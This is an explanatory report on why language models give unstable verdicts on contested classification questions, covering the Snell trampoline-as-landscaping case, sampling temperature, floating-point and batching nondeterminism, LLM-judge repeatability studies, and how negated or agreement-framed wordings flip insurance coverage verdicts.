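# Prompt sensitivity and sampling variance when AI models answer contested classification questions

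## What a contested classification question is and how a model comes to answer it

A classification question is contested when competent people who know the facts disagree about whether a case falls under a category. Examples are whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping" and whether a research grant "relates to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). People now put such questions to large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. The prompt is all the text given to the model, including the instructions, case description and answer options. The verdict is the category label the model returns, such as "yes", "no" or "not at fault". Verdicts on contested questions can change when someone repeats the question or rewords it.

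The trampoline question comes from a lawsuit. James Snell, a landscaper in Fairhope, Alabama, sank a family's trampoline into their backyard. To do this, he dug a pit, laid a drain and built retaining walls of concrete block capped with wood. A few years later a girl was hurt when, according to her father's complaint, she fell and struck her face on the wooden edge. Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy applied only to injuries arising from "landscaping", which the policy did not define. The trial court held that the everyday meaning of the word excluded trampolines. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), a federal appeals court upheld the result without deciding what the word meant, because Snell had ticked "No" beside a question about erecting recreational or playground equipment on his insurance application, and Alabama law makes the application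 part of the policy.

Judge Kevin Newsom, who joined Branch's opinion and also wrote separately, had by then spent hours on the word "landscaping." Dictionaries did not help much, because a definition limited to natural features would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one limited to decorative work would exclude regrading a yard to keep the basement dry. He asked two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that yes, it can be considered part of landscaping. Google's Bard answered that it depends on how broadly one defines the term, and called the matter one of opinion.

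### Why a category question can be hard

Some classification questions are hard only because facts are missing. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether Snell's insurance covered the accident but leave out the application form, which decided the appeal. Adding the form settles whether he was covered, but not what "landscaping" means. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a study of labeling errors, uses "impossibility" for cases where the data contain too little information to determine the label. The remedy is to repair the data or drop the case. Strictly, a question that is hard for this reason alone is not contested, because the disagreement ends once everyone has the facts. The two kinds of question look alike from the outside, and a model told to answer yes or no will usually give a verdict on both.

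A vague boundary is a different problem. Planting a hedge is landscaping and rewiring a kitchen is not. Between them lie a hedge with a low wall, a patio, a sunken fire pit, a trampoline in a pit, a swimming pool and a garage. No single step along that row is obviously the one where landscaping stops, and more facts about Snell's drain would not reveal it. (Philosophers dispute whether a hidden sharp line exists.)

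A term may also have several meanings. "Landscaping" arguably has a narrow sense, work on plants, and a broad one, any reshaping of the grounds. Bard explained that the trampoline fits only the broad sense. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give a clearer example from annotation, the labelling of texts by hand. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator can mark Berlin as a location or as an organisation until the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* would class this as "ambiguity", meaning that the instructions do not settle the label, and recommends better instructions. These work well for a word with two senses, but they work for a vague word only if whoever writes them draws a line that ordinary usage does not supply.

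Some disagreements are over values, and better instructions can suppress these but not resolve them. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though readers differ on whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. They call such inputs "polyphonic", meaning that they allow several valid perspectives. They keep "ambiguous" for inputs that lack context, which is close to what *Data Annotation as Measurement* treats as impossibility, so "ambiguous" refers to different faults in the two works.

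Real questions mix these. For example, whether a grant to recruit rural students into nursing "relates to DEI" depends partly on which sense of the phrase the asker means and partly on what they think the category is for.

How common each cause is depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes earlier work in which Sandri and colleagues sorted disagreements into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common cause in offensive-language detection, as one would expect, but this is weak evidence about insurance terms. Sloppy annotation matters for any task, though. Some annotators misread the text or lose attention, so a split vote does not by itself prove that a question is contested.

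### Why there may be no answer key

The usual test of a classifier compares its labels with an answer key. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how evaluators apply this test to an LLM judge, a language model used to grade or classify texts. Several people rate each item, and the evaluators merge the ratings into one "gold label" and count how often the model matches it. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. When the item or the criterion is ambiguous, or the raters disagree on principle, several ratings may be correct and the gold label is an artefact of the merging.

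A forced choice between yes and no makes this hard to see. Suppose 100 people consider the trampoline, 60 answer yes and 40 answer no. Perhaps 60 of them are sure that it is landscaping and 40 are sure that it is not. Or perhaps all 100 find both answers reasonable and lean slightly towards yes when made to pick. The tally is identical. Guerdan and colleagues express the relation as

O = F(E θ)

where θ holds the shares of people who, on careful reflection, would endorse only yes, only no, or both. E adds slips of attention, F describes how people who endorse several options choose one of them, and O is the tally that the evaluator sees. Without knowing E and F, nobody can work back from O to θ. Their remedy is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable. The difference has practical effects: in a test with five commercial models rating toxic comments, the judge that the usual method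 selected performed 34% worse than the one selected when the evaluators allowed for multiple reasonable ratings.

Clear cases can still test a model's accuracy. A model that classifies kitchen rewiring as landscaping has made a mistake, and mistakes like that can reveal a bad classifier. The trampoline question has no established correct answer, because the appeals court declined to give one, but researchers can still test whether the model's verdict is stable and whether it resembles people's judgments.

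### From prompt to verdict

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model produces a reply. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into numbers. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, governed by weights that come from training on very large amounts of text. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. After "For a long time I went to bed", a good model gives "early" a high probability and "crackers" a low one. The software then selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

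Just before the probabilities come raw scores, called logits. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all tokens:

p(yes) = e^z(yes) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The margin is the difference between the token scores of the two leading verdicts. If "Yes" scores 12 and "No" scores 11, the margin is 1, and "Yes" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "No". At a margin of 3, "Yes" is about 20 times as probable, and at a margin of zero the two are equally probable. These figures assume that the software uses the scores unaltered. A setting called temperature can alter them, which changes how often the software picks an answer other than the highest-scoring one.

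ChatGPT's reply to Newsom opened with "Yes", so its first token gave the verdict and the explanation that followed built on it. Many current models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The margin at the verdict then depends on that reasoning, and the software also had to select each token of the reasoning.

Researchers can get a clearer measurement by asking for the verdict immediately. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, rewrote the landscaping dispute as a short story about a contractor named John and asked whether his insurance covered him, yes or no. In their basic question format, they added the cue "Final answer is:" and measured the probabilities of the first token, counting "yes", "Yes" and "YES" together. They warn against treating these probabilities as confidence. A probability of 0.9 on "yes" describes how often the model would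 produce that word, not how likely the verdict is to be right.

Chatbot users see less of the prompt than researchers do. The chatbot's software adds a hidden system prompt to the user's question, along with earlier turns of the conversation and sometimes material from past sessions. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send the model different prompts.

### One reply is one draw

Waldon and colleagues point out that a language model has no single output, because its reply depends on the prompt and on how tokens are selected. The "yes" that Newsom got from ChatGPT was therefore one draw under one wording, and it does not show whether another draw or another wording would have produced the same answer.

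Sampling variance is the variation in verdicts across runs of an identical prompt. In *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert report putting Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. They counted 68 versions of yes, 18 replies that amounted to no, and 14 that said it could be landscaping under certain conditions. At those rates, two separate runs would land in the same group only about 51% of the time. Some of that instability depends on how the replies are sorted, because saying the work "can be" landscaping is close to saying it "could be" if conditions are met. If the conditional replies are counted as yes, the figure rises to about 70%.

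The other unknown is whether an equivalent prompt would give the same verdict. Prompt sensitivity is variation in a model's answers between prompts that are meant to ask the same thing but are presented differently. Waldon and colleagues put Newsom's question to Ministral 8B, a small open model, and it classed the trampoline as landscaping, specifically "hardscaping". When they added the follow-up "If not, what would you call it?", the model replied that such work is not typically considered landscaping. They had set the temperature low and fixed the random seed, the number that starts the selection process, so that others could reproduce the result. They drew only one reply per prompt from one model, and they present the reversal as an example of what can happen, without estimating how often it does.

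Both changes are flips, meaning that the verdict differs between two runs meant to test the same question. When an identical prompt is repeated, the question is clearly the same. In the second case, Waldon and colleagues regard the added question as neutral, but a critic could answer that it raises the possibility of a no, and that a person might reasonably respond to the hint. Every measurement of prompt sensitivity therefore depends on a judgment about whether two prompts are equivalent.

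The two kinds of variation can also occur separately. Purushothama and colleagues read probabilities directly instead of sampling replies, so when the favoured verdict changed between their question formats, random token selection could not have caused the change. A model whose margin is near zero under every wording would often change its verdict when asked the same question repeatedly, even if rewording made no difference.

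Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how a model's replies are distributed. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams asked ChatGPT whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard are "vehicles", ran each prompt 100 times and compared the results with a survey of more than 2,800 people. They argue that the distribution of replies is more useful evidence of ordinary meaning than the single best reply. Lee and Egbert object that 100 replies from one model all come from a single source and can't substitute for asking 100 people. They are right that the replies shouldn't be called a poll, but the proportions could still match those among people, and Engel and McAdams needed the survey to check this.

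### Stability, correctness and agreement with people

A model's verdict can have any one of three properties without the other two. It is stable if it stays the same when the question is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. It is correct if it matches the right answer, where one exists. It agrees with people if it matches what human judges conclude.

A program that returned "covered" for every insurance claim would be perfectly stable, but it would be wrong to say that a policy on car accessories covers a broken tooth, and no human judge would agree with it. Some real models come close to this. Purushothama and colleagues gave 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models. Under the plain yes/no question, three of the models each gave a single verdict for all 138, and the researchers compare such models to stopped clocks. The majority of people surveyed chose "covered" in 84 scenarios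 and "not covered" in 54.

Botanists class the banana as a berry, though most shoppers would not. If a model answers "berry" on one run and "not a berry" on the next, its first answer is correct even though the model is inconsistent and most shoppers would disagree.

A model's answers can also agree with public opinion without being consistent or correct. Suppose a survey found that 68% of people called Snell's trampoline job landscaping. ChatGPT's 68 yeses in 100 would match the public's answers almost exactly, but any one reply could still be yes or no, and no answer key would establish which was correct.

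A model's strong preference for an answer doesn't guarantee that people will agree with it either. In one of the 138 scenarios, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's probability for "covered" exceeded its probability for "not covered" by 0.85, so repeated draws would return "covered" roughly nine times in ten, but only 17% of the people surveyed chose that answer. Across all the scenarios, GPT-4 matched human opinion better than any other model in the study. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may match human opinion more closely, but measuring this requires a survey of people as well as the model's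 probabilities.

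## Why the same question can get different answers when it is repeated

Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times in the same words and got a mixture of answers. Most variation of this kind is deliberate, because the software picks each token by a random draw weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A user can often turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero. Some variation remains even then, because of how computers round numbers and how companies run their servers.

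### The draw at the verdict

Before it turns scores into probabilities, the software divides each score by the temperature, T. Suppose that "Yes" and "No" are the only tokens with a real chance of coming next. Then

P(yes) = e^(z(yes)/T) / (e^(z(yes)/T) + e^(z(no)/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z(yes)/T) leaves only the difference between the two scores, which is the margin, m:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

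Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, give the same curve for a temperature of 1.

If a model answers "Yes" with probability P, two runs disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), because "Yes" then "No" and "No" then "Yes" each have probability P(1 − P). Repeat agreement, the share of cases in which a model gives the same verdict twice to an identical prompt, is therefore 1 − 2P(1 − P).

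| Margin (m) | Temperature (T) | P(yes) | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 21% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 4% |

The chance of a flip is highest at a margin of zero, where it is 50%, and a margin of 0.4 at a temperature of 1 comes close to that. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 more than halves the flips, but temperature never changes which verdict leads. The network's scores are the same in the first three rows, so "Yes" leads by the same small margin in each.

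The formula can also be solved for m/T, which is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P) if a model returns "Yes" with probability P. If each of Lee and Egbert's 68 versions of yes and 18 of no had come from a single draw between two tokens, m/T would be about 1.3, and two runs that each gave a plain yes or no would disagree about a third of the time.

In real services, other tokens are also possible, such as the "It" that opens "It depends". Many services also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to some total, often 95%, and discards the rest. At a margin of 4 and a temperature of 1, "Yes" alone has 98%, so the software would discard "No" and every run would return "Yes". At a margin of 0.4, the software would keep both tokens, and flips would be as common as they would be without top-p.

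### Reasoning before the verdict

A model that writes out its reasoning samples hundreds or thousands of tokens before it reaches a verdict. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describes how one different word can change everything that follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token texts, though a model gives almost all of them a negligible probability.

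The chance of a "yes" is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(yes) = sum over r of P(r) × P(yes | r)

where r stands for one particular text of reasoning. Suppose that in half of all runs the model begins by describing landscaping as work on plants, and arrives at the verdict with a margin of 4 in favour of "No". In the other half it begins with reshaping the ground and arrives with a margin of 4 in favour of "Yes". Anyone who inspected the verdict token in a single run would see a probability of 0.98 and might conclude that the verdict was stable. Two runs would in fact disagree half the time. The instability is all in the reasoning, and the margin at the end doesn't show it.

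When a model reasons before answering, its verdict at temperature zero may not be its most common verdict. Suppose the reasoning can begin in three ways. One has a probability of 40% and leads to "No", and the other two have 30% each and lead to "Yes". Sampled runs end in "Yes" 60% of the time, but at temperature zero the software always takes the 40% opening, so every run ends in "No".

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so the prompt may differ on the second run. Hydari and Iqbal count this as a separate source of variation because web pages can change even when the random draws are fixed.

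### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

With the temperature at zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token. Replies to the same prompt often still vary, even though this should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by an AI company, traces the variation to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits. If a machine kept only three, 1,230 + 23.4 would come out as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a test in the Thinking Machines analysis, adding the same eight numbers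 in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

A model computes a token's score from a very large number of sums. If something changes the order of the additions, the last digits of the score change. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher.

Researchers disagree about what changes the order of additions. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do thousands of additions at once. A common explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that the order depends on which part of the chip happens to finish first. Thinking Machines objects that a large matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result each of the 1,000 times it was run on a GPU, and that all the calculations in a normal language-model run behave this way.

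Its own explanation is that batch sizes vary. To use the chip efficiently, a server processes several people's requests together, and the number depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up each sum to suit the batch size, so the same question may go through one order of additions at three in the morning and another at noon. The number of other requests in the batch can affect the reply, but their content doesn't. A program is "batch-invariant" if it computes exactly the same numbers for a request whatever the batch size, and standard serving software is not. The same problem affects servers that use other kinds of chip.

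A later experiment supports this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each input alone twice and then in a batch. The two solo runs always chose the same token, but the batched run sometimes chose a different one.

*Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post on the Thinking Machines work, reports that a model given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different long replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs produced one token and 8 produced another, and further splits followed.

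### How much the hardware matters

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect across 12 hardware configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and kept the temperature at zero. On a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. For a model from the same family that does not write long reasoning, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. Longer replies have more points at which two possible next words are nearly tied and the choice between them can change.

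The number format made a large difference. Most models run in 16-bit formats, and the common BF16 format keeps so few digits that it stores 1.00012 as 1. On a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the reasoning model's replies diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

The 90% figure includes replies that differ by a single word, so it overstates how often rounding changes the verdict, which is what matters to someone who wants a yes or no. Accuracy on the same problems had a standard deviation of only about one point, so most of the divergent replies probably reached an equally right or wrong answer by a different route, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the accuracy figure.

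Yuan and colleagues show one near-tie. In one configuration, "know" had a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" had 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The margin of "know" over "have", measured in log-probability, fell from about 0.12 to just below zero.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty looked at many such cases, mostly in a model with half a billion parameters. They compared the model's preferred token at 32,640 points when an input ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 320 points in BF16, at 45 in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than BF16, and at none in FP32. In a separate FP16 run, all 62 changes occurred where the margin was below 0.05. When a version of the model trained to answer mathematics questions ran in BF16, half of the changes occurred at margins of 0.125 or less, and the largest margin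 at which rounding changed the preferred token was 0.5.

These numbers give a rough idea of which verdicts rounding could flip at temperature zero. A margin of 4 is far too large. A margin of 0.4, which produces a flip in almost half of all pairs of runs at a temperature of 1, would be safe in FP16 and would flip only rarely in BF16. Rounding therefore threatens a verdict given straight away only if the margin is very small. These measurements are of ordinary words and figures in small models, so the exact limits may not carry over to verdicts from large ones.

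Fu and colleagues studied the same noise by recording the probabilities. They ran each prompt 50 times in changing batches, on four models and four kinds of chip, including one from Huawei. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably from run to run, and those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range, but the curve that turns a margin into a probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. At a temperature of 1, raising the margin by 0.1 adds about 2.4 percentage points to P(yes) if the margin starts at 0.4, and less than 0.2 points if it starts at 4.

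They conclude that rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. This is plausible for a long text, because rounding shifts the probabilities at many tokens. For a single verdict token, rounding matters much less than the random draw. If it moves P(yes) from 0.60 to 0.62, the chance that two runs disagree only falls from 48% to 47%.

The studies conflict on whether larger batches cause more variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that size made almost no difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that batching changed nothing for texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. For texts of 384 tokens, it altered the margin at over half of all points in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in a batch of 32. A model tested with prompts of one length could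 therefore give perfectly repeatable results that become variable when a paragraph is added to the prompt.

Server operators can remove this source of variation, but doing so takes more computing resources. Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and computing time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. The other option is batch-invariant software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a deterministic mode in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, slowed most workloads by 25% to 45%. People using a commercial chatbot can't make these changes themselves.

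### New versions and other hosts

Rounding changes a margin by a fraction of a point, but replacing the model can change it by any amount because the new version has different weights. A chatbot may give one verdict consistently in March and the opposite verdict just as consistently in September. Companies update their chatbots often, sometimes without changing the name, and retire old versions. Nobody can now repeat Newsom's query to Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024 and has since moved to newer models.

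Changing the host can have a similar effect even if the model's name stays the same. Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. One company may compress the weights to save memory, and another may add its own system prompt. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version, numerical precision and request routing among the things that alter the scores before any token is drawn. Customers of a managed service usually can't control these and may not know that they have changed. Fu and colleagues point to research on detecting hosts that quietly substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

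Answers that are repeatable over an afternoon may therefore not be repeatable over a year. A researcher can get both kinds of repeatability by downloading the weights and keeping the software and hardware fixed. With a commercial service, the researcher can test whether answers repeat over an afternoon but can't guarantee that they will repeat a year later.

### How often judgments change on a rerun

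Direct measurements of repeated judgments come mostly from research on LLM judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested only two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 tasks, each with two competing answers. Each judge compared the answers 50 times per task at a temperature of 1, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Both judges are small OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed.

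The study's "flip rate" is the share of the 50 runs that departed from the most common verdict. It ranged from 0% to 46% for one judge and from 0% to 56% for the other, and could exceed 50% because there were three possible verdicts. The average was 13.6%, but few tasks had rates near that. The medians were 4% and 6%, so each judge was nearly consistent on half the tasks, but on 8 of the 29 it flipped in more than a fifth of runs.

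Yagubyan's estimate that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun is too low. It uses the flip rate, which is the share of runs that differ from the majority answer, and two runs disagree more often than that. If 30 runs favour the first answer and 20 the second, the flip rate is 40%, but two new runs would disagree 48% of the time. Converting each task's flip rate in this way gives an average chance of disagreement of at least 18% for both judges.

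Some of this inconsistency is not sampling variance. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the prompts were not identical, and a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would look inconsistent for that reason alone. The shuffling may also have affected the follow-up test at temperature zero, which used 10 runs per task. The average flip rate in that test fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching. But one task still split evenly, which is more variation than measurements of rounding would suggest, and a change of order could produce such a split.

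Yagubyan also made the tasks hard on purpose by choosing pairs of answers similar in quality. When the judges scored each answer separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The results are therefore a poor guide to everyday grading, but arguably a better one to contested questions, where the leading verdicts are also close.

The verdict may also depend on which model is used. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini, came from the same company, but their most common verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 tasks. On some of these tasks, the runs were so evenly split that chance may explain the difference. Chance probably doesn't explain it on one writing task, where GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini favoured the other answer in 28 of its 50.

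Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, kept the prompt fixed and ran three open-weight models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, which is close to the questions in this report, the model reads an article and a summary and classifies the summary as consistent or inconsistent with the article.

They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label dominates, because a model that answers "consistent" at random 95% of the time would agree with itself on about 90% of summaries. On the summaries, Llama 3.1 scored 0.33, a DeepSeek-R1 model 0.63 and Qwen 3 0.79, just under the 0.8 that researchers commonly expect of human annotators.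 All three models did worse on a second task, which, like Yagubyan's, was to choose the better of two responses. Qwen 3 was again the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Asking the models to reason step by step left these scores almost unchanged. This is unsurprising for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which write out reasoning anyway. Llama is the better test, and its score went from 0.326 to 0.322.

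Haldar and Hockenmaier tested the effect of temperature by switching sampling off, so that each model would always give the same label, and comparing the labels with those of human annotators. They report that agreement with the annotators fell, as measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Model | Average single run | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
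|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

At temperature zero, the models scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an ordinary single run, a loss no larger than the standard deviation between runs. This is weak evidence that temperature zero makes verdicts worse, even though all three models moved in the same direction. They scored 1.4 to 3.0 points lower at temperature zero than with a majority vote over three runs, but this larger gap mainly shows that voting helped. The two effects may share a cause. If a model reasons before answering, a vote over sampled runs tends towards the verdict that most of its reasoning supports, while temperature zero follows a single line of reasoning.

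It is unclear how the models compare with people on this point. Haldar and Hockenmaier had no data on how often a human annotator would change the label if shown the same summary again.

### What a fixed seed or temperature settles

Computers produce "random" draws from a formula, so the same seed gives the same draws. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a sampled reply is fully repeatable when the seed, weights, prompt, sampling settings and underlying arithmetic are all the same. Researchers who run their own models can meet all these conditions, and repeatable replies help them check someone else's work or find a fault in a program.

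A verdict produced with a fixed seed is still a random draw. At a margin of 0.4 and a temperature of 1, about 40% of seeds give "No". Someone who happens to choose one of them can reproduce "No" every time and publish the seed as proof that the result is repeatable, although most other seeds would have given "Yes".

When a model gives its verdict immediately, temperature zero has the advantage of returning the most probable verdict rather than one picked by chance. But it returns the same "Yes" whether the margin is 0.4 or 4, so the user doesn't see the varying answers that would reveal a close call under repeated sampling. If the service reports token probabilities, a single run can show how close an immediate verdict was. Measuring this for a verdict that follows reasoning requires more sampled runs.

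## How rewording the question changes the verdict

Rewording the question changes the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. Temperature and seed only affect how the software picks a token from those scores, so setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't stop a new wording from changing the verdict. A model can consistently give one verdict for one wording and the opposite verdict for another. Researchers have measured this effect on insurance claims, contract disputes and the grading of other models' output. Its size depends heavily on the model, how much the wordings differ and how the researchers count the changes.

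### How wording moves the scores

The model computes its scores for "Yes" and "No" from every token in the prompt, including words that a person would skim. In training it learned which words tend to appear together, so swapping a word for a near-synonym brings in slightly different associations. "Accurate" and "factually correct" mean much the same when applied to a statement, but people also call thermometers and archers accurate. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a test of how rewording affects LLM judges, adds that one phrase may have appeared more often than the other in a model's training data.

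Some wordings also invite a particular answer. Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions that asked for agreement, such as "Do you agree that...?", swayed models' answers. They also cite research showing that models handle the word "not" poorly.

Agreement and negation can flip a verdict in different ways. Take the question whether a policyholder is covered, and let m be the margin of "Yes" over "No". Let c be how strongly the facts favour coverage, and b the push towards "Yes" that comes from the wording. As a rough approximation:

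Plain question ("Is he covered?"): m = c + b

Negated question ("Is he not covered?"): m = −c + b

Negated question, with the "not" overlooked: m = c + b

If c is 1 and b is 0, the model answers "Yes" to the plain question and "No" to the negated one, and both answers mean he is covered. If b is 1.5, the margins are 2.5 and 0.5, so the model answers "Yes" both times and the verdict changes from "covered" to "not covered". A model that overlooks the "not" also answers "Yes" both times, even if b is 0.

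The two faults look the same in a single case but differ across many cases. A push towards "Yes" shifts every case's score by the same amount, so a strong claim still scores higher for coverage than a weak one. Overlooking the "not" reverses that order. Purushothama and colleagues found signs of both in one model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. When they asked whether it agreed that the policyholder was *not* covered, nearly all its verdicts were "not covered", although its probabilities still weakly followed the views of the people surveyed. When they asked directly whether he was not covered, that relationship was reversed.

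Rewording a question can also change the threshold a case has to meet. The statement "The Sun is 150 million kilometres from the Earth" is close enough for most purposes, though the distance varies by a few million kilometres over the year. A reader might accept it as "factually correct" but hesitate to call it "accurate", or the reverse. Bellibatlu and colleagues use both phrases in their test and concede that they may imply different thresholds even though the subject is the same.

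A shifted threshold matters little when the case is clear, but in contested questions people often disagree about the threshold itself. Whether a nursing grant "relates to DEI" depends on how close the relation must be, and "has to do with DEI", "concerns DEI" and "is about DEI" arguably require three different degrees of closeness. Nobody can say exactly where in that series the wording stops being a paraphrase and becomes a new question.

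People's choices also change with how someone describes the options, which psychologists call the "framing effect." *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to LLM judges, which users expect to be stable and impartial.

### Nine forms of one insurance question

In the largest experiment on wording in disputes over categories, Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios. Besides the plain yes/no question discussed earlier, they asked about every scenario in eight other forms, without changing the policy or the facts. They then translated every answer into "covered" or "not covered", so "No" to "Is John not covered?" counted as "covered".

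For each model and scenario, one verdict wins a majority of the nine forms. The researchers counted how often each form produced the other verdict, and their counts give these shares of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario:

| Form of the question | Gave the minority verdict |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John *not* covered? | 24% |
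| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is *not* covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is *not* covered? | 44% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |

Adding a "not" to the request for agreement produced the largest single contrast the researchers report. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the base version, trained only to continue text, and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions. With 138 scenarios, that is a net change of more than 60 verdicts for each version.

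Both verdicts appeared somewhere among the nine forms in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations. This count is a poor measure of instability, because one dissenting answer out of nine is enough for a combination to be included. If every model had chosen each answer by tossing a fair coin, all nine answers would have matched in only about one combination in 256, and both verdicts would have appeared in about 2,062 combinations, almost exactly the observed number. The sizes of the majorities show, however, that not all the models were answering at random.

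GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios (91%). Coin tosses would do so 18% of the time. None of the other 14 models exceeded 71%, and the one-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama never reached seven. It split five to four on 129 scenarios. A model that answered "yes" to every question and always picked the same letter would split five to four on all 138, because "yes" means "covered" in some forms and "not covered" in others. This Llama's inconsistency therefore probably comes from giving the same answer whatever the question, and is weak evidence of how it reads insurance policies.

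The count of 2,061 is more useful as a measure of how easy prompt shopping would be. Prompt shopping means trying different prompts until one returns the verdict one wants, so a single form that works is enough. Even with GPT-4, someone using the nine forms could have obtained either verdict in 133 of the 138 scenarios. The researchers warn that parties with a stake in the outcome could exploit this.

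Some of the nine forms are hard for people as well. Someone quickly answering "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered?" might say the opposite of what they meant. GPT-4's probabilities for this form differed most from its probabilities for the plain question. An error on this form might reflect poor handling of double negatives rather than an inconsistent interpretation of the insurance policy.

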